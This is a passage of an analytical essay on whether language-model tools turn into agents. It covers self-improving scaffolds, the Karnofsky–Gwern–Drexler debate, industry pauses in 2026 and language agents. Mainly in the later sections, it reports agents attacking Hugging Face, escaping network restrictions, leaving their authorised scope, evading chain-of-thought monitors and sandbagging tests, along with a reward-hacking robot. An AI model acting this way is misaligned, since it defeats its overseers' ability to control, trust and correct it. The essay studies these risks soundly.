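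Veedrac's model has also had some tuning, which should favour good answers. But Veedrac acknowledges that its training did not optimise it to give answers so much better than those it learned from. The story assumes that skill with ordinary text carries over to extraordinary answers. Best-of-*n* could select for such answers, but only within the limit calculated earlier.

Programs like the paperclip script are also much more common than they were in 2022. BabyAGI, a similar program, appeared on the public web in 2023, and many others followed. A base model trained on recent text might write one because people often do. Researchers could test this by giving the paperclip prompt to two base models, one trained on text from before 2023 and one on later text, and counting the programs that call a language model. If only the model trained on later text writes them, imitation is a better explanation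 than optimality. If neither model writes one in 3,000 samples, the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

Even heavily trained models sometimes give generic advice. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, had Claude Code work on 30 software problems, review the sessions and propose changes to its own scaffold. Most of its 125 proposals referred to something that had happened in the session. But of the 43 about linting (automatic checks for errors and poor style in code), 18 recommended a practice regardless of what had happened.

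### Who runs the script?

A predictor can't start a loop that it writes. Veedrac accepts that a model whose code nobody runs appears much safer than an agent trying to get its code run. One commenter replied that someone would run it, and that people were already connecting GPT-3 to the command line. Veedrac answered that GPT-3 was too weak to be a serious danger, and that refusing to run a stronger model's code wouldn't be enough, because text can affect the world in many other ways.

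Scaffolds such as Codex have since made running code routine, so a model with the necessary permissions and access to a language model could write the paperclip script and run it in the same turn. The argument that no engineer is needed therefore holds only after someone has built the scaffold and granted that access.

### Are agency and optimisation independent?

In the comments, Veedrac described agency as mainly a way to put power to use. Being an agent doesn't make a dog dangerous, and a nuclear weapon takes a lot of optimisation to produce but isn't an agent. A commenter disagreed that agency and power are independent, because an agent has to think while it carries out a plan, not only beforehand. Veedrac answered that the model in the story also chooses each step in light of earlier results, and that choosing good steps is still a different ability from carrying them out.

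The distinction is clear for a single step, because a given input produces the same probabilities whether or not a scaffold runs what the model writes. Over a whole run, though, the input contains results that exist only because something carried out the earlier steps. Acting thus improves later choices, and the commenter is right about long tasks. But Veedrac is right that the part that acts can be very simple if the model is strong.

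Another commenter pointed out that a highly optimised answer can be harmless, such as the length of a piece of wood measured to the nearest atom, even if the equipment needed to measure it is dangerous. Veedrac agreed, and explained that this answer is safe because it can only be a number, whereas a plan or a program can contain almost anything. The risk therefore depends on how many kinds of answer the system can give, as well as on how strongly it optimises them. This is a good reason to restrict a system's output even when it isn't an agent.

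### Models that design scaffolds

Several research groups now have models write the programs that run models. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave GPT-4 a framework of fewer than 100 lines and asked it to invent new agents. Each agent was a program that called GPT-3.5. The system ran each program on a set of questions, had GPT-4 fix any errors, and added the program and its score to an archive. GPT-4 received the archive before designing the next agent.

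After 30 rounds, the best agent answered 53.4 percent of a set of maths questions correctly, while the best human-designed agent answered 39.0 percent. The gain on graduate-level science questions was only three percentage points, which could be chance. All the tasks were single questions with no environment to act in, so these agents were just arrangements of model calls.

The archive of earlier designs may not have helped. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compared a designing model that received all the earlier designs with one that received only the seven it started from. On new questions from four datasets, agents from the first averaged 52.2 percent and agents from the second 55.9 percent. The best starting design scored 49.0 percent. Most of the difference came from one dataset, and the researchers ran each version only three times,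 but there was no sign that the model had learned from its earlier designs. The automated designs also cost more per correct answer than the starting ones, except on two datasets, where they became cheaper after about 15,000 questions.

Later systems gave the model that designs the scaffold far more information. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) let Claude Code search the code, scores and full run records of every earlier scaffold, and in the most demanding setting Claude Code read a median of 82 files per round. On a set of text classification tasks, the typical scaffold it wrote scored 50.0 percent when Claude Code had access to the run records and 34.6 percent when it did not.

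The same method produced the scaffold with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The search started from two hand-built scaffolds, one of which scored 74.7 percent. That difference is one or two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and the search used the same tasks as the final test. Zhang and colleagues report that another automated method, AHE, raised GPT-5.4's score on this benchmark from 69.7 to 77.0 percent.

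Claude Code is a scaffold that people built. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) came closer to Veedrac's story by having each model rewrite the scaffold it was running in. The 49-line starting scaffold contained a few sentences of instructions, a command-line tool and a plain agent loop. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 tasks, received the complete records and edited the scaffold, while its weights stayed fixed.

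| Model | Change in average score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.26 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.95 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.93 points (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Below the starting scaffold |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold grew to 430 lines in the first of three runs. The model added code to shorten long outputs, compact the history and have its work reviewed independently. The final scaffold performed about as well as Codex, so the original 49-line scaffold had been only about five points behind. This supports Veedrac's claim that the acting part can be crude. But the weaker models improved their scaffolds little or made them worse, so not every predictor can improve a loop.

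The scaffolds also did not improve explosively, although Xu limited the number of rounds and new lines. On five other benchmarks, the scaffold from the first run beat the original by about 12.5 points on average, but most of that gain came from a single web-search benchmark. In earlier trials without a limit on new lines, the scaffolds accumulated rules that were useful only for individual tasks.

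Restrictions also helped in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026). Changing one part of a scaffold at a time and checking each change before accepting it solved 37.5 percent of a set of software problems. This did better than letting a model rewrite everything at once and used less than a quarter as many tokens. In Veedrac's story, by contrast, the programs become organised without anyone checking them.

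Some products let people request an agent in plain language. In *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), a developer describes the agent they want and confirms the details. Another agent then writes its configuration and prompts, tests it and proposes fixes. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that changes its own scaffold over months of use, subject to review. The agent reached record scores on three benchmarks, but the study followed only one agent, and the models that reviewed its changes may miss the same errors it does.

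In all these cases, people asked for an agent or a better scaffold and supplied something to run it, whereas the user in Veedrac's example asked only for paperclips. The experiments show that capable models can write and improve a loop, but they don't test whether a model would write one in response to an ordinary request.

The models had also learned to do this kind of work. Lee and colleagues say that their designing agent "is not a raw next-token model", and that its task closely resembles how coding assistants read, write and run code in training. They think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4, which is closer to Veedrac's model because it came out before developers routinely trained models in agent loops, but it too was following instructions to design agents. A modern coding agent is probably more likely than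 Veedrac's model to respond to a request by writing a loop, because training has rewarded it for solving problems with programs.

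## Does competition push tools to become agents?

In the experiments with self-improving scaffolds, people got agents because they asked for them. They could instead have asked an AI for advice and acted on it themselves. Some writers argue that people won't keep using AI only for advice, because they will lose to competitors who let it act. The argument grew out of a dispute over a proposal for making advanced AI safer.

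### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent. The online post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique. His main example of an alternative is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

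Karnofsky expressed the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, using the data available | The same |
| 2 | Show the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky believed programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software. IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also display its leading candidates with a score for each. Other writers had imagined a safe AI as an oracle, a system with its own goals that people lock up and question. Karnofsky's tool has no goal beyond the calculation, so he saw no reason to expect it to mislead anyone. People could inspect its reasoning and use it to test an objective before giving that objective to an agent.

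A tool version of the price function example would display each proposed edit. The user would apply it, run the tests and paste the error message into the next request. The model would receive almost the same text as in the agent loop and predict almost the same edits, but the user would spend perhaps a minute or two per round doing the scaffold's work.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool must collect data, which is an action. He replied that a tool can recommend collecting more data and explain why, and that people can stop reviewing certain kinds of request once they have seen that its recommendations are sound. This answer weakens his position more than he acknowledged, because people who drop their checks one at a time will eventually have an agent, even if nobody decided to build one.

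### The economic argument

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one economic and one to do with intelligence. The economic argument has four premises:

1. The steps that nobody speeds up limit how fast a whole process can run.
2. As AI systems improve, the person who approves their actions takes up a growing share of the time and corrects fewer mistakes.
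3. Removing that person therefore saves time and money, and the saving grows as the AI improves.
4. People want results more than advice, and in markets and wars those who get results faster displace the others.

Gwern concludes that people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

The claim about the steps that nobody speeds up is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If a step takes a fraction *f* of the total time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by

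$$\frac{1}{f + \frac{1-f}{s}}$$

The overall speedup can never exceed 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of the original time that a person spends checking. If an AI works on a task for 54 minutes and a person then checks the result for 6 minutes, *f* is 0.1. The table shows what happens if the AI becomes faster and the person doesn't.

| AI's time per task | Tasks in eight hours, with the check | Tasks in eight hours, without it | Output without the check, relative to output with it |
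|---|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 8 | 8.9 | 1.1 times |
| 5.4 minutes | 42 | 89 | 2.1 times |
| 0.54 minutes | 73 | 889 | 12.1 times |

A company with the slow AI has little reason to drop the check, but a company with the fast AI gives up more than nine-tenths of its possible output by keeping it. Gwern says that removing a step that takes 10 percent of the time raises output by no more than 10 percent, but the limit is about 11 percent, because 60 minutes become 54. He correctly says that if a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, the algorithm can never run more than twice as fast as it does now while that person stays involved.

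The table assumes that one person checks every result. A company could instead have that person check one result in ten, which would cut the average check to 0.6 minutes per task and let the fastest AI complete 421 tasks in eight hours. It could also hire more people to check results in parallel, which would cost more in wages but remove the limit on output. Neither change helps when each decision has to be fast, as in trading or missile defence, so the case for agents from Amdahl's law is clearest there.

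Gwern's claim that people want results is appealing, since people who ask for directions want to arrive, but one of his examples doesn't fit it well. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that used reinforcement learning to take the later effects of its recommendations into account. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. But both systems displayed suggestions for a person to click on, so both were tools in Karnofsky's sense. The new system differed because it learned to lead users toward different viewing habits.

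Gwern calls Google Maps a "secret agent" because it affects the world and receives feedback on a measurable goal. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, and Google can measure how changes to the program affect its use. This is a good objection to Karnofsky's example. A company that competes for users has reason to optimise what its tool displays, and a tool can come to steer people without gaining any new ability to act.

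### When checking is worth the delay

The best support for the premise that human checkers correct fewer mistakes as AI improves comes from chess. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, sometimes errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mainly prepare opening moves.

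He adds that human error causes most airline accidents and that pilots may not make flights safer overall. This example is weaker, because accident statistics omit the accidents that pilots prevented.

A simple calculation shows when a check pays for itself. Let *e* be the share of results that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that the checker catches, *a* the rate at which the checker introduces new errors, *L* the loss from one error, and *c* the cost of a check. The check is worthwhile if

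$$(e\,d - a)\,L > c$$

Suppose a check costs $6, one result in 100 contains an error, and the checker catches half of the errors and adds none. The check pays if an error costs more than $1,200. If the AI improves so that one result in 1,000 contains an error, the threshold rises to $12,000. If the checker also introduces an error in one result in 2,000, it adds as many errors as it catches, and the check is worthless however much an error costs. Roughly the same thing happened in chess, where engines became so strong that human corrections stopped improving their play.

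Competition should therefore lead companies to remove checks first from low-stakes, reversible work, such as edits to code that has good tests. Checks on payments or medical treatment should last much longer. Liability slows their removal further by making the company bear more of the loss. A law that requires a human decision, if it binds every competitor, removes the choice.

Copying an agent also makes its errors more harmful, because a company may run thousands of copies that all make the same mistake, while one employee's mistake affects only that employee's cases. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. He uses the example to show that trading firms can't have many people in their loops, but it also shows that leaving people out can badly hurt a firm.

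Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of correlated failures, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He expects the pressure to adopt them to continue regardless, citing the US military. The Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that they were becoming rubber stamps. By 2019, some Pentagon papers discussed autonomous weapons that people would audit only after the fact.

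### Drexler's services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a different picture of where competition leads. He argues that people value AI systems for the services they provide, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. His model, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can expand to cover any task without a single system that pursues its own goals.

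He compares this with the classic idea of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that improves itself and acts on broad goals. In his view, neither economic nor military competition requires such a system, because a collection of services could do the same work. The services would also be easier to test. One system could propose a plan, others could look for flaws in it, and developers could replace any of them separately. Competition to do a limited task well would favour systems that devote no resources to anything else.

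Drexler agrees with Gwern that the need for speed will lead people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, because those who don't will lose. Strategic decisions usually allow more time. A government may revise its nuclear strategy over decades, for example. Even when a person is in a hurry, an AI good enough to make an excellent strategic decision can suggest several excellent options, and the person can pick one within seconds. Handing over the decision would save very little time and would risk the AI choosing something people don't want. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority.

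Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "agent". A coding agent that edits files until the tests pass is an agent in Gwern's sense, because it acts, but Drexler would count it as one of many services. The economic argument is a good reason to expect systems that act without asking permission at every step, but a much weaker reason to expect systems that choose their own long-term aims, because a company gains nothing when its software pursues aims the company doesn't share.

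But a series of tactical decisions can add up to a strategic one. An agent that chooses every step of a six-month software project will settle much of the program's design along the way, and its manager may never face a separate strategic choice. Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions works best when the important decisions come at known times, as in a planned revision of nuclear strategy.

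Drexler's model also fits AI today less well than it did in 2019. He expected broad ability to come from combining many specialised systems. Developers now use the same post-trained model to translate, write code and search the web by changing its prompt and tools. A general system is therefore easier to build than he expected, though companies still sell it largely as separate services. He also conceded in 2019 that people could use services to build AGI agents, and that someone probably would "unless actively prevented".

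### The intelligence argument

Gwern considers the economic argument the more familiar of the two and puts more weight on the other, which has three premises:

1. Answering a question well depends on many choices, such as which examples to learn from, how long to compute and which sources to consult.
2. A system can learn to make these choices from their results, using the same methods that teach a system to act.
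3. Learned choices eventually produce better answers than fixed rules, especially on hard problems.

It follows that even someone who only wants answers should prefer an agent.

A system can gain a lot by choosing its own data. Suppose a system must find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If someone else picks the test temperatures at random, the system needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it picks them itself, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time, and ten tests are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, for this toy problem, the number of tests needed for an error of *ε* falls from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*).

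But the gain comes from choosing the tests, and a tool can do that too. It can recommend a temperature, wait for a person to run the test, and then recommend the next one. This is Karnofsky's answer to the objection about data collection, and it works here because ten tests take a person little effort. When learning takes millions of trials, relying on a person becomes a serious obstacle because the human step is too slow, as in the economic argument.

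Some learning does take millions of trials. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength and into positions that never occurred in the collection. But it played these games inside a computer and learned from its own moves without acting in the world, so a company could train a system this way and still use it only to recommend moves.

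Many of Gwern's other examples are similar. He counts the choices a network makes while computing an answer as actions. These include attention, which gives different weights to different parts of the input. By this definition, every modern language model takes actions, even a base model that only outputs probabilities.

| Where the choice occurs | Example | Does it affect anything outside the system? |
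|---|---|---|
| During a computation | Weighting parts of the input, deciding how long to compute | No |
| During training | Selecting which examples to learn from | No |
| In the design of a network | Setting the number of layers | No |
| In an environment | Moving a robot arm, running an experiment, changing a file | Yes |

Gwern replies that there is no firm boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers that a system can learn to control. That is true, since even a web search uses a server, but mistakes in some layers can do far more harm than mistakes in others. His evidence shows that developers will use reinforcement learning to build better predictors and tools. It shows much less about whether those systems need permission to change files, send messages or move machines.

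### How much comes from static data?

Another objection is that a system already gets most of its intelligence from learning on static data, where nothing it writes has any effect. Pretraining takes an enormous number of small updates, and a system that had to act and wait for a result before each one would learn far too slowly. For early chat models such as GPT-3.5, pretraining used nearly all of the computation, and the training that turned the predictor into a useful assistant used little. On this view, tools and agents specialise. A large predictor supplies most of the intelligence, and a small amount of further training and a scaffold turn it into an agent where one is useful.

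PaLM's results in the household games support this view, since it was a base model. But the text a base model learns from was written by people who ran experiments, tried repairs and recorded what they learned, so the model benefits from their choices. Gwern makes a similar point about Go, where human games are much better training data than random boards because they concentrate on the tiny fraction of positions that matter. Human games also have gaps, so a program that has learned only from them can lose to a strategy so bad that no person would play it.

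The proportions have also changed, because developers now use reinforcement learning on a large scale. In any case, anyone who raises the objection accepts that people will turn predictors into agents. The objection weakens the claim that agents think better, but not the economic argument.

### The short proof

Gwern also gives a brief proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can do everything that a tool can do, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate. If *A*_tool is the set of things a tool can do, *A*_agent is the larger set available to an agent, and *V* is the value of the outcome, then

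$$\max_{x\,\in\,A_{\text{agent}}} V(x)\ \ge\ \max_{x\,\in\,A_{\text{tool}}} V(x)$$

The inequality is correct, since adding options can't make the best available one worse. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and whether it applies to real systems depends on several assumptions.

Gwern states two of the conditions himself: the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it runs long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool's advice is worth 1 unit per request. An agent's work is worth 0.8 units on each of the first 50 requests, while it learns, and 1.2 units on each one after that. After *n* requests, where *n* is at least 50, the agent has produced 1.2*n* − 20 units and the tool *n* units, so the agent is worse for any user with fewer than 100 requests.

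Language models have had the same problem. GPT-4o did better with the fixed steps of Agentless than with SWE-agent, and PaLM did slightly better on HotpotQA without a search tool, because neither was good enough at using its extra options. Newer models use such options well, so this objection weakens as training improves.

The proof also assumes that the system maximises what people actually value. A real system maximises a score, and a larger set of actions contains more ways to raise the score without doing the job. New actions can therefore reduce the true value, even though they can't lower the best achievable score. In Thaman's tests, removing the shortcuts reduced the number of completed tasks very little.

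Finally, the proof assumes that people treat a tool and an agent the same way. But a hospital may let an advisory program read its patient records and refuse that access to a program that can send messages. The agent would then have less information than the tool, and its larger set of actions might not make up for that.

### Can people agree not to build agents?

Even if agents outperform tools, people could decide not to build them. Karnofsky considered the argument that teams racing for power would choose agents. He replied that a team that launched an agent for that reason would be ignoring ordinary caution and wouldn't stop to apply a theory of safe goals either. The remedy would be security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents.

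Commenters on the post disagreed about whether that could work. One compared agents to the atomic bomb, which scientists built once they knew it was possible. Another pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, no country has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread lasting radiation. But the same commenter added that a cobalt bomb needs a large industry and a political decision, whereas an agent needs only know-how once computers are powerful enough. A cobalt bomb also has no commercial use.

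The usual objection to proposals for restraint is that a single defector can defeat them. The chance that someone defects depends heavily on how many developers there are. If each of 100 developers independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. With six developers, it is about 74 percent.

Both cases apply to language models. Only a few companies can train the strongest models, so they could conceivably reach an agreement. But a scaffold needs only about 100 lines of code, and nobody can stop people from writing one. Any effective restriction therefore has to apply to the models, for example through the companies that run them. Once a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download, restricting that model is no longer possible.

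One defector is enough to create an agent, and that may be all that matters if the agent is dangerous enough. But this doesn't automatically force everyone else to follow. To displace tools across a whole market, the defector must also find customers, get insurance and stay within the law. If one bank used an illegal lending agent, other banks would not all have to adopt it.

### The record since 2023

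Developers began turning language models into agents almost as soon as the models were good enough to try it. AutoGPT and BabyAGI both appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. That speed confirms that some people will build agents if they can, but not that agents outcompete tools. AutoGPT often stalled, and its users were acting more on curiosity and hope than on any advantage over their rivals.

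By 2025 the leading companies had made agents their stated goal. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues against building superhuman AI, collects their announcements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". Google announced agents that learn a task after a user shows it to them once. *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes all this to demand from users and enthusiasm among investors. The announcements are good evidence of the companies' intentions, but companies that sell agents would make such announcements whether or not the agents gave customers an advantage.

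McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent.

The rise in adoption is what the economic argument predicts, but the flat earnings figure has several possible explanations:

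- Agents may not yet bring much advantage, and companies may be adopting them out of fashion or fear of falling behind.
- The advantage may take more than a year to appear, because companies have to reorganise their work first.
- Competitors may all gain at once and pass the savings on to their customers as lower prices, so that nobody's profits rise. Gwern's argument is compatible with this outcome, since a company that stayed out would lose money.

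McKinsey's two figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. That would require comparing the market shares of companies that use agents with those of similar companies that don't.

People have also given their agents more freedom, though the available figures come from companies that build agents. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. OpenAI announced the same month that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more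 than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

The interventions matter for the economic argument because it treats the person mainly as a source of delay. If more than half of the long tasks that succeeded needed help, removing the person would presumably have made many of them fail. For work of this length, people in 2026 still helped more than they slowed things down, unlike chess players after 2007.

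In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher reports a similar experience as a user. Coding agents now work for 30 minutes or more without interruption on problems that used to involve much more human steering. He thinks the resulting code is worse than what he and others produced with such tools the previous autumn, but he expects the practice to spread anyway because he doubts that people can opt out of it.

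Ronacher's clearest example is security. Attackers and honest researchers can run loops to find flaws in a program whether or not its developers use loops themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, use little AI in its core development as far as he knows, but they are overwhelmed by reports of possible flaws, most of them now written by AI. He expects defenders will eventually need loops of their own, at least to sort the reports and reproduce the flaws.

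The odds support him, because an attacker who makes enough attempts will probably find even a rare flaw. The attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, while defenders have to deal with every report they receive. An attacker also has no reason to care about liability or code quality, the main reasons for a company to keep a person in the loop.

But sorting reports is a job for a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since a program can reproduce a flaw on an isolated machine and show the result to a person. The pressure on curl is therefore a stronger reason to use loops than to let them change curl's code.

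Ronacher also expects pressure from rivals. A team of five might do what once took fifty, or might use an agent to copy a competitor's product. He gives no figures for how often this happens, and he notes that careless work will be penalized in some fields. More troubling, he suggests the change could be hard to reverse. If loops write, review and repair a program for long enough, its developers may no longer understand it well enough to maintain it without agents. A company could then depend on agents even if they had never given it an advantage.

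### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, some of the leading developers restricted their own agents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

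In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause nearly all training, evaluation and operation involving tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the decision to an agent that got around its network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. As OpenAI worded it, the pause temporarily turned its strongest agents back into tools. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

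These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the economic argument, that competition prevents any company from holding an agent back while its rivals carry on. OpenAI gave up a planned release while its competitors were releasing theirs. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first.

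They fit Gwern's full conclusion quite well, because he allows for agents that are considerably worse than tools. An agent that attacks another company or leaves its permitted scope can cost its developer more than a slow human check would. OpenAI also said that it would resume the paused training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Neither company proposed to replace agents with tools permanently.

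Competition still influenced how far companies would commit. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. With this policy, a company that takes the risks seriously came close to stating the defector problem explicitly. Anthropic did pause some of its work six months later, but only for weeks.

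A few weeks after the August pauses, the companies began to discuss restraint together. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match that commitment. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, but implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

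On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. The signatories include most of the frontier companies likely to break an agreement to build only tools. As reported, though, the accord covers how companies supervise their systems and doesn't limit building agents, so it doesn't test whether such an agreement could hold.

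### What would count against the argument?

Gwern writes that the pressure toward agents "will always be there", even where law or fear stops people from adopting them. In that form, no observation could contradict him, because he can attribute every failure of agents to spread to some counterweight. A testable version has to specify where agents should win and how soon. Several observations would count against it:

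- Companies that keep a person in every decision hold their market share against companies that don't, in fields where the AI makes fewer mistakes than the checker and no law requires a check.
- The adoption of agents stalls for several years while the agents become more reliable. McKinsey's 13-point rise in one year points the other way.
- A system that can only answer questions does as well as an agent on hard research questions, when both have used the same total computation in training and use. This would count against the intelligence argument and leave the economic one standing.
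- Most of the leading developers keep a class of agents off the market for a year or more, and customers don't move to the companies that still offer them.

The pauses of 2026 had lasted only weeks by early October, too short for many customers to change suppliers. If OpenAI kept tool use switched off in its strongest models through 2027 and its customers stayed, that would be strong evidence against the economic argument that competition pushes tools to become agents.

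## Is an agent built around a predictor safer than one trained to pursue goals?

If competition is likely to produce agents anyway, it matters which kind people build. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend language agents. In a language agent, a program repeatedly calls a language model and keeps the agent's beliefs, desires and plans in files as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which GPT-3.5 planned each resident's day from a written backstory and a list of memories. One resident, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election, a goal stored in a file anyone could open, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

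They compare such agents with systems that learn from a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent would be told to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model would not interpret flipping the brick as following that instruction.

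Seth Herd made a similar case weeks after AutoGPT appeared, in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023). The argument has four premises:

1. People give the agent its goal in plain language, which the model interprets much as a person would.
2. The agent's plans are text, so people can find out what it is going to do and why.
3. The model that writes the plans has no stake in the outcome and no reason to mislead anyone.
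4. A person or another model can check each planned action before the scaffold carries it out.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents are easier to align with what people want, and easier to stop if they go wrong. They apply this conclusion to Carlsmith's (2021) estimate of the chance that people permanently lose control of advanced AI, if someone builds it. Each row in the table is conditional on the rows above it being true.

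| Step | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

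The large reductions probably count the same advantage more than once. The second and third rows apply only if safe systems turn out to be much harder to build, either because language agents disappointed or because developers chose something else. In that case, the agents' readable files would be less likely to help with the later steps. If the tenfold reduction applies only to the first row, the total is about 1 percent. All these figures also depend on the four premises, which developers' work since 2023 has made less certain.

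### Goals in plain language

Models usually interpret instructions correctly. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), agents that had learned to open chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when they had more than they needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted that a language agent would collect only the keys it could use, because its model has information about what keys are for.

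Arghal and colleagues came close to testing this with a grid agent, which sometimes fetched a key it had no use for. This failure was milder than the one Langosco and colleagues found, since most of the agent's runs were almost faultless. But stating a goal in plain language evidently doesn't remove every habit learned in training.

Herd expected some of these problems, warning that an agent could misread its goal or lose it among subgoals, and that its behaviour would shift if it kept learning. A harmful goal is also as easy to write in English as a good one. Someone had already created ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT with the goal of destroying humanity, though it was too weak to make progress. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave such deliberate misuse out of their estimate.

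When Herd later reviewed his post, he decided that the biggest advantage of these agents was that developers train language models to follow instructions as people intend them. That is a good reason for optimism about giving agents goals in English, but it depends on changing the predictor through post-training, because a base model only continues a document.

### Readable plans

A scaffold needs commands in a form it can run, so an agent's actions stay visible in its records. The reasons for them appear mainly in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models sometimes argued for an answer the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4, didn't get the same result, and were not very worried about the problem.

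According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes, had fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes the fall as substantial.

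Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results come mostly from tests that asked for evasion. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

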